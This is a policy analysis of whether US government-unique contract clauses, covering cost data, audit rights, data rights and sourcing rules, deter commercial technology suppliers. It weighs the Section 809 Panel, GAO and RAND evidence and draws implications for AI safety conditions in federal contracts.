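# Do government-unique contract clauses deter commercial technology suppliers? The evidence, and what it implies for AI safety conditions

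## What is a government-unique clause, and how could it keep a supplier away?

A government-unique clause is a contract term that federal buyers require and ordinary commercial customers do not. The United States government puts such terms in most of its contracts, from those for cleaning services to those for software subscriptions. Some protect public money, such as those that let federal auditors examine the seller's records. Others have little to do with the purchase itself. For example, the government's clauses for commercial contracts include one against human trafficking and one that encourages contractors to ban texting while driving.

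Critics of federal purchasing have long argued that these terms drive commercial technology firms away from government work. A term that made the sale of an AI model depend on testing before release, incident reports or an outside audit would also be a government-unique clause, so suppliers' responses to older clauses are part of the evidence on how AI developers might respond.

Congress created the Section 809 Panel to simplify defense purchasing. The panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) traces the clauses to two roles that the government plays at once. It is a buyer that needs terms on inspection, invoicing and termination much like any customer's, but it is also a sovereign that uses the contract to carry out public policy. The policy terms cover how the supplier runs its business as well as the product it sells.

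### The parts of a federal contract

Two companies making a deal usually start from one side's standard form and negotiate. A federal contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, instead assembles the contract from numbered clauses in a regulation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchasing, and the Defense Department adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Each clause has a prescription, which is a rule on when the officer must insert it, such as in contracts above a certain dollar value or for a certain kind of product. Many clauses appear in the contract by number and title only, so the supplier has to look up the text.

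Some clauses also have a flowdown requirement, which means the main contractor must pass them on to its subcontractors and suppliers. A company can therefore be bound by federal terms without ever dealing with a federal agency.

In the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, Congress tried to shorten the list for commercial products and services, meaning those of a type that a company sells or offers to the general public. The rules called these "commercial items" until 2021, when a Federal Register notice, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2021), split the term in two without changing its scope. Congress directed regulators to write a separate list for commercial purchases, limited as far as practicable to clauses that a law or executive order required or that matched standard commercial practice. It also exempted commercial purchases from any procurement law enacted after October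 13, 1994, unless the law carried civil or criminal penalties or expressly overrode the exemption, or regulators determined in writing that an exemption would not serve the government's interest. Even so, the number of clauses that might apply to a commercial purchase grew from 57 in 1995 to 165 in 2017, by the Section 809 Panel's count.

The government has been rewriting the whole FAR since 2025. Virtually all agencies already use interim text, according to the law firm Wiley's September 25 alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, has formally proposed eight of the twelve rules that would make the rewrite permanent. It has given no date for final rules, and comments on the latest four proposals close on October 19. According to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026), one of those four would abolish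 the omnibus clause that bundles many of the government-unique terms in commercial contracts and have each clause's own prescription specify whether it applies to commercial purchases.

The interim text on commercial purchases in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* broadly shows the rules a commercial seller faces today. Agencies must buy commercial products where these meet their needs, and they may not use contracts that reimburse the seller's costs. They take software under the licence offered to the public if it is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets the government's needs, so an agency has some room to ask for more than the public gets. The contracting officer may adapt the main commercial clause to customary practice, except for the paragraphs that implement statutes, including those on disputes, payment and the examination of records. An agency can waive a clause as inconsistent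 with commercial practice only if the clause implements neither a statute nor an executive order, and only with approval from above the contracting officer. The contracting officer therefore usually has no power to remove a statutory clause when a supplier asks.

For defense purchases, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, in force since February 1, 2026, lists about thirty further clauses for commercial contracts, each with its own conditions. A longer table covers special cases such as working dogs, anchor chain and star trackers.

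The Defense Department can also avoid most of this structure by using an other transaction agreement (OTA), a binding contract for research, a prototype, or follow-on production of a successful prototype. According to ACC (2025), the association of corporate lawyers, OTAs are not subject to the FAR and DFARS, the statutes on competition, contract disputes and technical data, the law on cost or pricing data, or the Cost Accounting Standards. The two sides negotiate their own terms on these matters.

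OTAs still have limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the ordinary ceiling at $500 million for a prototype project and $100 million for follow-on production. Above that, department leaders must find in writing that the work is essential to critical national security objectives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, a prototype agreement must also meet one of several conditions, such as significant participation by a "nontraditional" contractor or a one-third share of the cost from outside the government. Procurement integrity law and fiscal law still apply, as the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* notes. An OTA removes the clauses that the regulations would have inserted automatically, but an agency can still insist on a term it cares about.

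### Who counts as a nontraditional defense contractor

Several exemptions depend on whether a company is a "nontraditional defense contractor," a misleading name because companies that do defense work can qualify. The U.S. Code defines the term as an entity that is not performing, and has not performed for at least the year before the department solicits sources, any defense contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards. Those standards are the government's rules on how contractors measure their costs and assign them to contracts.

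The definition contains no test of size, age or nationality. The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), by two lawyers who represent contractors, explains who qualifies. Every small business does, because small businesses are exempt from the standards. A company of any size also qualifies if its defense work consists of commercial sales or competed fixed-price contracts, even if that work is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The definition applies to each legal entity separately, so one subsidiary can qualify while its sister company does not. A firm that loses the status through a single contract regains it a year after performance of that contract ends.

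Federal rules subject foreign manufacturers to only two of the nineteen standards, so these companies can never come under full coverage. On the lawyers' reading, this makes even the largest arms makers in allied countries permanently nontraditional. That reading favors the lawyers' clients, and the lawyers concede that pending regulations could still change some of this, for example by treating a corporate family as one entity.

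Nontraditional contractor status became much more valuable in December 2025. Section 1826 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 exempts nontraditional contractors from certified cost or pricing data, from the FAR's principles on allowable costs, and from the DFARS rules on accounting, estimating and purchasing systems. A senior contracting official can reimpose these requirements only through a written determination, with notice to Congress. The status is also becoming easier to keep. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* reports that the same act raised the contract threshold for the Cost Accounting Standards to $35 million and the threshold for full coverage to $100 million. The CAS Board, which writes the standards, proposed rules in March 2026 to implement the new thresholds.

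A figure for awards to "nontraditional" contractors cannot by itself show that new firms have started selling to the government, because it includes both startups new to federal contracting and established suppliers that have sold to the Pentagon for decades.

### Five terms and what they make a firm do

**Cost or pricing data.** When competition does not set the price, the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data statute can require a supplier to disclose the facts behind its price, such as labor rates and vendor quotes, and to certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If the data are defective, the government can recover the overcharge. Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) reports that the requirement now starts at $10 million, up from $2.5 million, for contracts entered into after June 30, 2026. Sales of commercial products are exempt.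 A firm covered by the statute needs accounts that show cost by product, which a software company with one large engineering payroll may never have kept.

**Audit rights.** The commercial clause lets the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine records that relate to the contract. The firm has to keep those records for years after the last payment and provide them on request. Few private customers would get such access to a vendor's files.

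**Data rights.** For a commercial product, the government presumes that the seller developed the technical data at private expense and takes only the rights that the public gets. If federal money pays for part of the development, a different DFARS clause applies, and the government may acquire wider rights to use and share the results. A firm has to track which money paid for which component, mark its deliverables accordingly and defend the markings if the government challenges them.

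**Domestic sourcing.** Buy American rules, bans on goods from China's Xinjiang region, and limits on certain magnets and metals require a firm to trace where its components come from. Complying can mean questioning suppliers several tiers down or building a separate version of the product for the government, though a firm that sells only software has little to trace.

Defense contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defense information must meet a federal security standard, be assessed against it, and report any cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. A firm may have to move its government work onto a separate network and be certified before it can win a contract.

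A firm selling a commercial product is exempt from the first of these terms and from the harsher form of data rights, but the others can still apply. Which terms it faces therefore depends largely on whether the contracting officer accepts the product as commercial. The Department of Defense allows officers to treat anything a nontraditional contractor sells as commercial, but for most products does not require them to.

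### The decision to enter

Whether such terms keep a firm away can be put as a comparison. A firm gains by entering the federal market if

m × S > F + L + R + C

where S is its expected federal sales and m its profit margin before compliance costs, so that m × S is the profit on the work. F is the fixed cost of compliance: staff, systems, certifications, lawyers. L is expected liability, the chance of a violation multiplied by what it would cost. R is the value of the rights or control that the firm gives up, and C is the harm to its commercial business. C can be negative if a federal customer improves the firm's reputation.

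The False Claims Act accounts for much of L. A company that submits a false claim for payment, knowingly or with reckless disregard for its truth, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A private whistleblower can bring the case and collect a share. Every certification in a contract might turn out to be false. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* describes part of the exposure under the cost rules as tied to "accounting technicalities rather than performance".

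In this invented example, two firms each have a 30% margin and $3 million in fixed compliance cost, and the other terms are zero. The numbers in the variations below are also invented.

| | Smaller federal seller | Larger federal seller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected federal sales | $5 million | $50 million |
| Profit before compliance | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Fixed compliance cost | $3 million | $3 million |
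| Net result | loss of $1.5 million | profit of $12 million |

The two firms face the same clauses and earn the same margins, but only one enters. A firm breaks even at $10 million of federal sales, which is $3 million divided by 0.3.

A supplier must pay some of the fixed cost before it knows whether it will win the contract. Suppose a newcomer must spend the $3 million first and has a one-in-five chance of winning the $50 million contract. Its expected sales are then $10 million, and it would only break even on average. An incumbent that built its compliance department years ago faces almost no new fixed cost, so it will bid even when expected sales are much lower. A clause can keep newcomers out while barely affecting established contractors, some of which may even welcome it.

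The Section 809 Panel attributes deterrence to the clauses collectively, and the example also shows why the effect of any single clause is hard to detect. The smaller firm stays out unless its $3 million burden falls by more than half, so abolishing one clause that costs $200,000 a year would not bring it into the market. Abolishing the same clause would bring in a firm with $9.5 million in expected sales, which is $150,000 short of breaking even.

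Size does not always help. Suppose the larger firm also has $2 billion in commercial sales at the same margin, and the government asks for a term that its other customers or its employees dislike. If the firm expects to lose 1% of those sales, C is $6 million and the federal contract is still worth taking. If it expects to lose 3%, C is $18 million and the firm is $6 million better off refusing, even though it can easily absorb the compliance cost. A startup with no other customers has no such sales to lose and might readily accept the same term.

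### Responses short of staying out

A supplier that dislikes a term has other choices, and most of them leave it in the market.

The supplier can raise its price. To recover the full $3 million on the same volume, the larger firm in the example would have to raise its price by 6% and the smaller one by 60%, and few buyers would accept a 60% increase. When a supplier does recover the cost this way, the government pays for its own clauses and the count of suppliers does not fall.

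A supplier can set up a separate federal unit, with its own books and staff, so that the compliance costs and audits apply only to that unit. The Section 809 Panel lists this among the common results of government-unique terms. Because the law assesses nontraditional status separately for each entity, a separate unit can also protect the status of the rest of the group.

A manufacturer can sell through a reseller, a company that holds the federal contract and handles most of the paperwork in exchange for a cut of the price. Flowdown clauses may still apply to the manufacturer, and it may still have to deal with any changes the agency wants to its license terms.

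A supplier can bargain over a clause. It has the most room to do so in an OTA and the least where the clause implements a statute. It can also choose contracts by their clauses, taking competed or commercial work and declining the rest. The Government Contractor recommends this kind of planning and notes that the government itself prefers competed and commercial awards.

### Two kinds of objection, two kinds of evidence

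A supplier may refuse a term because it costs too much to meet (a burden objection) or because of what it permits or forbids (a content objection). One test is whether money would resolve the objection. If the government offered to pay the whole cost of a new accounting system, a firm with a burden objection would have no reason left to refuse. An offer to cover legal fees would not sway a company that will not let the government use its product for a certain purpose. In the model, burden objections fall mainly under F and L, and content objections mainly under R and C.

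Real objections often combine burden and content. A firm that resists a data-rights clause may mind the work of marking documents, the loss of control over its designs, or both, and it may accept some losses of control for a price. The distinction still matters because higher thresholds and simpler forms address a burden objection, while a content objection remains until someone changes the clause's text.

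Evidence on either comes in two forms. Stated evidence is what suppliers say deters them, in surveys, interviews, testimony and comments on proposed rules. Behavioral evidence is whether they bid, sign, raise prices, leave or stay out. The *Primer on DoD OTs* (2013) presents stated evidence as the literature typically does, describing many commercial companies as hesitant because of "what they perceive as rigid and significant compliance obligations" and because of the risk to their intellectual property. Perceptions matter, since a firm that wrongly believes its accounts will be open to audit may still stay away. But a supplier loses nothing by complaining, and a firm that would profit from lighter rules has a reason to overstate how much the present ones deter it.

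A company's behavior is harder to fake but also harder to interpret. A company may be absent from the federal market because it read the clauses and declined, because it found the sales cycle too slow, or because it never considered selling to the government. A company that signs may have accepted the terms gladly or charged extra for them.

Nobody can observe what a firm would have done without a clause, so researchers have to test for deterrence indirectly. They could use the new threshold for cost or pricing data. Since July 2026, new contracts worth between $2.5 million and $10 million have been free of the requirement to provide these data, while larger contracts still carry it. If the requirement had been keeping firms out, first-time suppliers should become more common in that band and not above it. The comparison would be imperfect, because suppliers and contracting officers can adjust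 a contract's size to keep it below the threshold, and because Congress exempted nontraditional contractors at any contract value only months earlier. Counting only new suppliers would also miss existing suppliers that had been charging more because of the requirement.

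## What did the Section 809 Panel find, and on what evidence?

The Section 809 Panel concluded that government-unique clauses collectively discourage commercial companies from selling to the Defense Department. It counted the clauses and traced the legal basis of each. It relied mostly on what people told it in meetings to assess how the clauses affect companies.

### The commissioners and their sources

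The panel had eighteen commissioners, and Deidre Lee was its chair when it issued its interim report in May 2017. Six commissioners were serving or retired generals or admirals. Some had also worked for contractors. Joseph Dyer, a former head of the Navy's air systems command, had been chief operating officer of the robot maker iRobot, according to a 2017 House Armed Services Committee hearing record. Larry Trowel had managed General Electric's center for government business practices. He had also led the team that wrote the Streamlining Act of 1994 into the FAR, so he had helped create the short list of commercial clauses that the panel found had grown too long.

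Congress asked the panel to review the Defense Department's acquisition regulations and recommend which ones to amend or repeal. The recommendations were mainly meant to make buying more efficient and maintain a lead in military technology, but they also had to preserve the "financial and ethical integrity" of defense procurement. The mandate did not require the panel to measure how many suppliers the regulations deterred.

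By the time of its interim report, the Section 809 Panel (2017) had met more than 200 government and industry representatives, including senior people from dozens of companies. Some of these companies sold to the Department of Defense, some wanted to, and some would not consider competing. Several company representatives told the panel that their organizations had decided against defense business because of complex federal laws and the department's own regulations.

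The panel's sample was not random, because it invited the public to get in touch and people with a complaint had the most reason to do so. In its later volumes, the panel often cites these conversations only as meetings with stakeholders, with a date or a range of dates, so readers cannot tell how many companies made a particular complaint or whether they had ever read a federal contract.

### 165 clauses and their legal basis

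In the first volume of its final report, from January 2018, the Section 809 Panel counted 165 clauses that the FAR and DFARS listed for commercial purchases. It checked each one against the grounds on which the Streamlining Act allows a newer law to apply to commercial contracts. It also checked them against a similar defense statute, which adds a ground for certain American-made goods and materials.

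| Ground for applying the clause to commercial purchases | FAR | DFARS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with criminal or civil penalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Statute that expressly mentions the exemption law | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Written determination by regulators | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| None of these | 66 | 71 | 137 |
| Total | 80 | 85 | 165 |

Writing in Defense News, Trowel called the results "startling".

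The 1995 list had 57 entries, all from statutes. By 2017 it had 122 entries from statutes, 20 from executive orders and 23 from agencies' own policies. The number of listed clauses grew faster in the defense supplement, from 23 to 85, than in the FAR, from 34 to 80. A company selling a commercial product to the government had to pass four FAR clauses on to its subcontractors in 1995 and 22 in 2017.

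The panel mainly blamed regulators. Almost none of these laws mentioned commercial purchases, and the panel took this to mean that Congress had chosen to exempt commercial sellers. The FAR Council and the Defense Department had applied the laws to them anyway.

The 137 clauses that met none of the criteria may still have been lawful. The government-wide exemption covers only laws newer than the Streamlining Act, and the defense exemption covers only laws enacted after January 1, 2015. The panel acknowledged that older statutes continue to apply to commercial purchases unless someone acts to remove them. Twenty-eight of the 80 FAR entries had been on the list since 1995, so most of those presumably never needed a written determination. The panel was also unsure whether the government-wide exemption covers laws that bind only the Defense Department, and wrote only that "an argument can be made"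 that it does. The count is therefore good evidence that Congress rarely used its override, but much weaker evidence that regulators broke the rules 137 times.

The total also doesn't measure the burden on a seller, because a contracting officer picks from the list and no contract carries all 165 clauses. The count gives every clause equal weight, so the one that encourages contractors to ban texting while driving counts as much as the one against human trafficking. The zero in the first row is little reassurance to a supplier, because a false certification of compliance can bring liability under the False Claims Act even where the underlying statute has no penalty.

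### What the panel wanted to do about them

Under Recommendation 2, regulators would have struck almost all the existing clauses from the list, moving a few into the basic commercial terms, and only Congress could have added more. A law would apply to commercial purchases only if its text said so and cited the exemption statute. Criminal or civil penalties in a law would no longer be enough to make it apply, and the FAR Council and the Defense Department would lose their power to make exceptions. The panel wanted even the six expressly authorized clauses removed, and asked Congress to reconsider the laws behind them.

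The panel accepted that the clauses "serve a worthwhile purpose" and could often be justified individually, but it objected to them taken together.

Recommendation 92, in the panel's third volume (January 2019), extended this remedy to flowdown, reasoning that fewer clauses in the main contract would leave fewer to pass on to subcontractors. By then, Congress had ordered regulators in two successive defense acts to reconsider their past decisions to apply clauses to commercial purchases. The Section 809 Panel wanted both orders repealed because it expected the same officials, using the same criteria, to reach the same result. It had precedents for this expectation. Congress had told the Defense Department in the defense act for fiscal 2008 to minimize such clauses, and the panel could not identify anything the department had done in response. The panel also knew of no action following a 2016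 report to Congress on defense-unique laws.

A separate proposal in the third volume would have gathered any remaining flowdown clauses for commercial subcontracts in one place. Massoudi, Mullaney and colleagues report in *Section 809 Panel*, a summary for clients of the law firm Pillsbury, that the panel regarded the number of clauses as "a real or perceived barrier to entry". The distinction matters because, if companies merely misjudge what the clauses require, clear guidance might help as much as repeal.

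Recommendation 35, the most far-reaching, would have replaced commercial buying at the Defense Department with three categories. The first covers "readily available" products, which customers can order without any customization by the seller. The panel's examples of services in this category include cloud storage and cable television. The second covers such products when the seller customizes them using commercial processes. The third covers products developed for a need that only the military has.

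For a readily available product costing less than $15 million, the contracting officer would no longer need to advertise the purchase. The officer would research market prices and then buy with a short purchase order or a government charge card, accepting the seller's own terms when using the card. Buy American rules and federal wage rates would not apply. The department would get no more intellectual property than the seller's other customers do. A Bloomberg analysis for the Section 809 Panel suggested that the threshold could cover up to 90% of the department's transactions and 55% of its spending in fiscal 2017, but those figures include contract modifications and many goods that would not have qualified.

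The panel recognized that such decentralized buying might lead contracting officers to buy more counterfeit goods or insecure software. It suggested lists of approved products, and cited an existing list for defense networks that includes only products the government has tested and certified. More generally, it wanted buyers to address technical risk when they specify what they need, rather than through standard clauses. Under that approach, a buyer could still require an AI model to pass a test before purchase. The test would be part of the product's specification, so it would not add a government-unique clause.

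### From clauses to missing companies

Companies of various sizes told the panel that they feared "hidden compliance traps" in the government's terms. They also worried about the overhead of compliance, which the panel described as "not readily measurable". In meetings during 2018, the panel heard that venture capital firms were advising software companies not to do business with the federal government, even through workarounds such as OTAs. Software companies and their investors also feared that the department would develop an idea with one company and then invite others to build it more cheaply.

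The fears about traps and overhead are objections to the burden of the clauses, while the fear of losing an idea is an objection to their content. A shorter list of clauses would not settle that fear unless the department also changed what it claims from its suppliers. Many complaints had little to do with clauses. In its interim report, the panel summed up what companies disliked as excessive layers, heavy paperwork and timeframes that do not suit most firms. Deleting clauses would not attract a company that stays away because an award takes two years.

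The Section 809 Panel had promised "data-driven" recommendations. Its data on the clauses are detailed, but the clause review contains no count of companies lost, no cost for any individual clause, and no comparison of how many firms bid on contracts with more or fewer clauses. As evidence that the number of suppliers was falling, the panel cited a forthcoming study that showed fewer prime vendors in 2015 than in 2011, and congressional testimony that the number of small businesses registered to sell to the government had dropped by more than 100,000. Neither figure isolates the effect of contract terms, and defense spending was falling in those years. The panel's account of the companies' reasons again came from its meetings.

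The panel's clearest named example is Ruger, a large handgun maker that chose not to compete to supply the Army's new pistol. The first draft of the Army's request for proposals ran to more than 350 pages, and Ruger balked at the administrative cost of complying. This is evidence of what a company did, though the panel took it from press coverage. The case also concerns one badly run competition, in which the Army had spent ten years on its requirements without settling the caliber. It provides little evidence about the standard clauses for commercial purchases.

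FedEx, another of the panel's examples, suggests instead that a small share of revenue does not by itself make a supplier stop selling to the Defense Department. The company received 40% of all the department's contract actions in 2016, but they brought in barely 1% of its revenue. The panel used these figures to show how little the department matters to such companies, but FedEx was still selling to it.

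The panel's closest approach to a behavioral test of its own was a comparison of spending. Federal News Network reported that the panel compared 2012 with 2017 and found a fall in the dollars spent through commercial procedures. The fall could mean that suppliers had left, or that officials, who decide whether a purchase counts as commercial, had become more cautious. The panel had heard of such caution from prime contractors, some of which avoided treating their own suppliers' products as commercial because government reviewers might later disagree.

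Some companies probably avoided government contracts because of the rules, since their representatives told the panel so. The panel's evidence cannot show how many did, which clauses mattered to them, or whether they would have sold to the government without those clauses.

### Objections from two authors of the 1990s reforms

Bill Greenwalt and Peter Levine helped write the commercial buying reforms of the 1990s, and both were longtime senior staff members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Greenwalt for the Republicans and Levine for the Democrats. In *What The 809 Panel Didn’t Quite Get Right* (March 2019), they agreed with the panel about the problem but attacked its proposed solution.

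Greenwalt and Levine had expected the Section 809 Panel to review the regulations one by one, as the Section 800 Panel had done for procurement statutes in the 1990s. They wanted it to name the clauses that the government should waive for commercial products and explain why in each case. The panel had called for something similar in its interim report, which asked for the costs of public policy requirements, including delays, to be weighed against what they achieve (quoted in Defense News, 2017). In its first volume, the panel instead sorted the clauses by legal basis and proposed removing nearly all of them.

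Greenwalt and Levine also thought the new marketplace structure unworkable. The middle category depended on "commercial processes and equipment", which the panel never defined. They argued that even the Joint Strike Fighter might qualify if the phrase meant whatever private companies use. The defense-unique category covered anything developed partly with the department's money for a military need, so the first government dollar spent on turning a Boeing 767 into a tanker would make the whole aircraft defense-unique. Commercial software almost always needs some modification for military use, so it could also lose its commercial status and attract the full set of defense terms. They warned that some companies would then stop selling their most advanced technology to the department, the outcome the panel had set out to prevent.

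The panel favored considering who paid for a product's development. It proposed that if a company develops a product entirely at its own expense, the government should buy it on commercial terms, even if only the military would ever want it. The panel would have added this rule to the existing definitions, which had been in use for 25 years.

Greenwalt and Levine do not independently test whether the clauses deter suppliers. They assert that the department's processes keep most of the commercial sector from working with the government, but they do not count firms either. By their figures, contracts under the simplified commercial procedures rose from 476 in 1996 to nearly 13 million in 2011, worth almost $75 billion, and the list of clauses was growing during much of that period. Commercial buying might have grown more with fewer clauses, but the clauses plainly did not stop it. Greenwalt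 and Levine also describe a form of deterrence that a count of suppliers would miss. A company may sell its standard product to the Pentagon but decline to adapt it, because adaptation could trigger government-unique requirements.

### The case for keeping the safeguards

The clauses and procedures that the panel wanted to remove served purposes, and critics of Recommendation 35 focused on the procedures. A company that loses a federal contract can normally protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, or to the Court of Federal Claims. An article on Pub K, a site for government contracts lawyers, said the proposal would end both kinds of protest for commercial purchases below $15 million, and probably for many above it. Federal News Network noted that the proposal would also end public advertising and the reservation of some contracts for small businesses,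 which would upset long-held assumptions about how public buying should work.

The panel answered several of these points. It argued that a formal solicitation adds little competition for products with publicly available prices, and that it shuts out companies unwilling to work through the paperwork. Under its proposal, the department would publish every award along with its market research and price comparison. A competitor could still protest to the agency, but only by arguing that the product was not readily available or that the officer had not done the required research. *809 Panel recommendation will bring more innovative small businesses to DoD*, by commissioner Charlie Williams and co-author Tsiopanas, defended a 5% price preference for small businesses, which would replace reserved contracts but leave the department's overall goals for small-business spending intact.

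These answers only partly meet the objections. Publication would help outsiders notice a bad purchase, but a company the officer passed over would have to complain to the agency that made the decision.

Trowel conceded that all 122 statutes served a public purpose. He argued that Congress should decide which of its purposes matter enough to burden a commercial sale, because regulators cannot reasonably do so. That is a fair point about responsibility, and Congress could have restored any clause it valued. But the panel would have deleted the clauses before Congress weighed them, so a useful protection might have lapsed simply because nobody in Congress acted to restore it.

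Suppliers also had reason to be cautious, because the panel's remit covered only defense purchasing. The law firm Wiley warned in its newsletter, *Section 809 Panel Recommends Major Changes to Department of Defense Acquisitions*, that defense-only reforms would widen the gap between military and civilian rules. A company selling to both military and civilian agencies could end up with more compliance work.

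### What the government adopted

Congress enacted all three statutory recommendations in the interim report within the year, but none dealt with contract clauses. They stated the purpose of defense acquisition, allowed longer contracts for fuel storage, and exempted business operations from a requirement to accept $1 coins. Congress later followed the panel's advice to define commercial products and commercial services separately. It did not adopt the larger structure of Recommendation 35. Commercial buying still has its own part of the FAR, and the current *FAR Overhaul* text still relies on the exemption laws that the panel wanted to tighten.

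The executive branch made the largest cut in commercial clauses more than six years after the panel's last volume. The FAR Council issued its rewrite of the commercial part on August 14, 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The rewrite cut the provisions and clauses in that part from 154 to 108, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*. That is 46 fewer, or 30%. GovWin IQ's *Navigating the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* puts the number removed at 40 and adds that fewer clauses now flow down to subcontractors.

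These figures are hard to compare with the panel's. The 154 covers the FAR alone, where the panel had found 80, so the two counts must use different criteria. The defense supplement, which held more than half of the panel's 165 clauses, has its own rewrite. The department's 2026 deviation has roughly thirty clauses, well below the 85 of 2017, but its long table of special cases makes a direct comparison unreliable.

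The reduction in clauses also somewhat overstates the reduction in requirements. The FAR Council dropped two "master" clauses, one of them the omnibus clause. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* explains that most of their items are no longer required, but the rest survive by other means. Deleting a clause also does not repeal the statute behind it. The panel had noticed this problem in the original 1994 reform, when Congress let commercial contracts omit certain clauses but left sellers bound by the underlying laws, such as the one requiring the use of American airlines. The panel could not see how that would lighten a seller's burden.

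## What do commercial companies say keeps them out?

The Section 809 Panel relied on meetings to learn why companies avoided defense work. More formal studies include those by a House panel in 2011 and 2012, the research organization RAND in 2014 and GAO in 2017, as well as two more recent annual surveys of people in the defense business. Suppliers in nearly all of these studies complain about contract terms, but they usually complain more about slow, complicated buying and unstable budgets. Most of these suppliers already sold to the government, so their answers are weaker evidence about the companies that stay away.

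### GAO's twelve companies

GAO's *Military Acquisitions* (2017) comes closest to direct evidence from companies that avoid the Defense Department. GAO interviewed representatives of 12 companies that did not typically do business with the department, choosing them by size, type of technology and amount of defense work. GAO grouped the deterrents into six areas: the department's complex process, concerns about intellectual property, an unstable budget, government-specific contract terms, long contracting timelines, and an inexperienced contracting workforce.

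GAO's summary does not rank the six. Two of them, government-specific terms and intellectual property, are about what a contract contains. The other four are about how the department buys and pays, and would largely remain even if every government-unique clause were removed.

One of the companies compared the cost of preparing a defense proposal with that of preparing a commercial contract for a similar product. The defense proposal took 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars, while the commercial contract took three part-time employees, two months and thousands of dollars. If the part-time employees worked half time, the defense proposal required 100 times as much labor.

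The gap is striking, but it comes from one company's own study, which covers only the work of making an offer. Some of those 25 people were presumably working out how to comply with federal terms, but GAO's figures do not separate that work from writing technical volumes or answering the department's questions. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the cost a shorter list of clauses would have saved.

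Company representatives told GAO that the six problems together led companies either to forgo defense business or to believe that their resources would be better spent on commercial customers. Only the first is a decision to stay out, because a company that holds the second view can still sell to the Pentagon when a contract is large enough.

Several of the twelve did so. Inside Defense, a trade news service, named five of them: Amazon Web Services, Cylance, Liquid Robotics, Microsoft and Palantir. It reported that GAO had picked the twelve because they had limited work with the department. For a company of Microsoft's size, "limited" may have meant a small share of sales but still a large sum of money. Tech Inquiry, which studies technology companies' government contracts, found that Palantir looked like a modest defense contractor next to Microsoft in federal procurement data.

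In May 2026 the Pentagon finalized agreements with seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to put AI on its classified networks, according to PYMNTS (2026), citing Reuters. Palantir is the leading vendor in commercial solutions openings, a simplified purchasing method that the government uses partly to attract newcomers. It won $27 million through them in fiscal 2025, 40% of the unclassified total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026).

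This later success shows that a company can describe a term as a deterrent in an interview and still become a major supplier within a decade, so three of the five named companies are poor examples of businesses that the rules kept out for good. The companies did not necessarily mislead GAO. They may have decided to pay for compliance once the expected sales were large enough, or waited for purchasing methods that suited them better. They had the money to wait and hire compliance staff, which a smaller company with the same complaints might not have had.

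### RAND's sixteen suppliers

In the fiscal 2011 defense authorization act, Congress asked for a review of barriers to new suppliers, and the Defense Department gave the work to RAND. The act treated a firm as nontraditional if its current defense contracts and subcontracts totaled no more than $500,000. That limit excluded the firms with large defense sales that can count as nontraditional under today's legal definition.

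Cox, Moore and Grammich (2014), in *Identifying and Eliminating Barriers Faced by Nontraditional Department of Defense Suppliers*, looked for such firms in three industries where the department wanted new ideas: navigation and detection instruments, custom computer programming, and research in the physical, engineering and life sciences. They sampled firms at random from the registry that companies must join before they can win most federal contracts, stratifying by how much of each firm's business was in those industries. Of the 141 firms they contacted, 16 (11%) agreed to an interview.

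All 16 firms had some defense contracts, with a median value of about $150,000. Fifteen had bid for other contracts and lost, and fifteen had worked as subcontractors. RAND had no usable data on small subcontracts and applied the $500,000 limit only to prime contracts, so some of these firms may have exceeded the limit if their subcontracts are counted.

The researchers deliberately left out firms that had never registered. They reasoned that the department should first turn to companies that had shown some willingness to sell to it, and called the unregistered ones "a second layer of study". That made sense for a client that wanted more bidders quickly, but it excluded any company that had looked at federal terms and decided not to register.

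The interviewees raised four barriers most often:

- They could not get answers from the department, whether about a request for proposals, their own qualifications or the reasons for a lost bid.
- Bidding was long, costly and repetitive, and to do it well a firm had to know the FAR as thoroughly as the contracting officers did.
- The agencies that manage and audit contracts were slow to correct errors and to release final payments, sometimes by years.
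- The wait between bid and first payment was hard for small firms to survive, and the money could be canceled even after an award.

Fewer than half of the firms mentioned any of the remaining barriers. Several of these do concern contract terms. A few firms objected to timekeeping and accounting rules that only the department imposes, some said officials had shared their technical ideas with competitors during bidding, and a few said export controls deterred them because they hoped to sell abroad.

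The low ranking of accounting rules and data rights may partly reflect how Cox and colleagues ran the interviews. To keep each one short, they asked about broad areas and raised individual barriers only if time allowed. They acknowledged that this might explain why two problems from earlier studies, a preference for large suppliers and weak skills among defense staff, did not come up. Particular clauses could have gone unmentioned for the same reason. Clauses also make bidding harder, since the FAR knowledge that firms found expensive is largely knowledge of what the clauses require.

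RAND also approached 19 defense staff. Three responded, all small business specialists. They agreed with the suppliers that bidders had to master the FAR and that large companies could do so more easily. They disagreed with the suppliers about accounting, saying most contracts with such firms were too small to need a separate certified accounting system. If they were right, some suppliers were worried about rules that did not apply to them. RAND did not settle whether the problem was the rules or the suppliers' understanding of them, but thought either could be a barrier.

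Tom McCuin, a retired Army Reserve officer writing for ClearanceJobs, complained that GAO's study three years later repeated RAND's method, mentioned RAND's study only in a footnote and produced an almost identical list. He also thought GAO had talked to the wrong companies. In his view, it had assumed that the best innovation came from giants such as Apple, Amazon and General Electric, when small businesses were producing the real advances in defense technology.

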